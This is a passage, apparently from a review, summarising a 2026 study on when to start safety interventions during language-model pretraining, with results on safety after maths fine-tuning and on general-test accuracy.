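The only direct test of several starting times comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The interventions included examples of refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. They began at the start of training, 20% or 60% of the way through, or not at all.

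With ordinary text generation, the models were safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further training on maths problems, which can weaken safe behaviour, starting at about 20% worked best. But starting from the beginning worked better when the generation method discarded text that the model associated with a harmful-content tag. Models that never received the interventions were the least safe immediately after pretraining.

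A delay therefore helped in some of these tests, but the first phase contained only safe text, so the delay could not entrench unsafe behaviour. A typical warm start does not restrict the first phase in this way. Changing the start time also changed the amount of safety data the models received, although more data did not consistently make them safer.

Average accuracy on general tests was 37.2% when the interventions began immediately and 35.6% when they began after 60% of training. This does not support the usual reason for delaying a penalty, which is that it interferes with learning the task. Unlike a heavy side-effect penalty, however, these interventions gave the model more to learn from and did not reward it for doing nothing.
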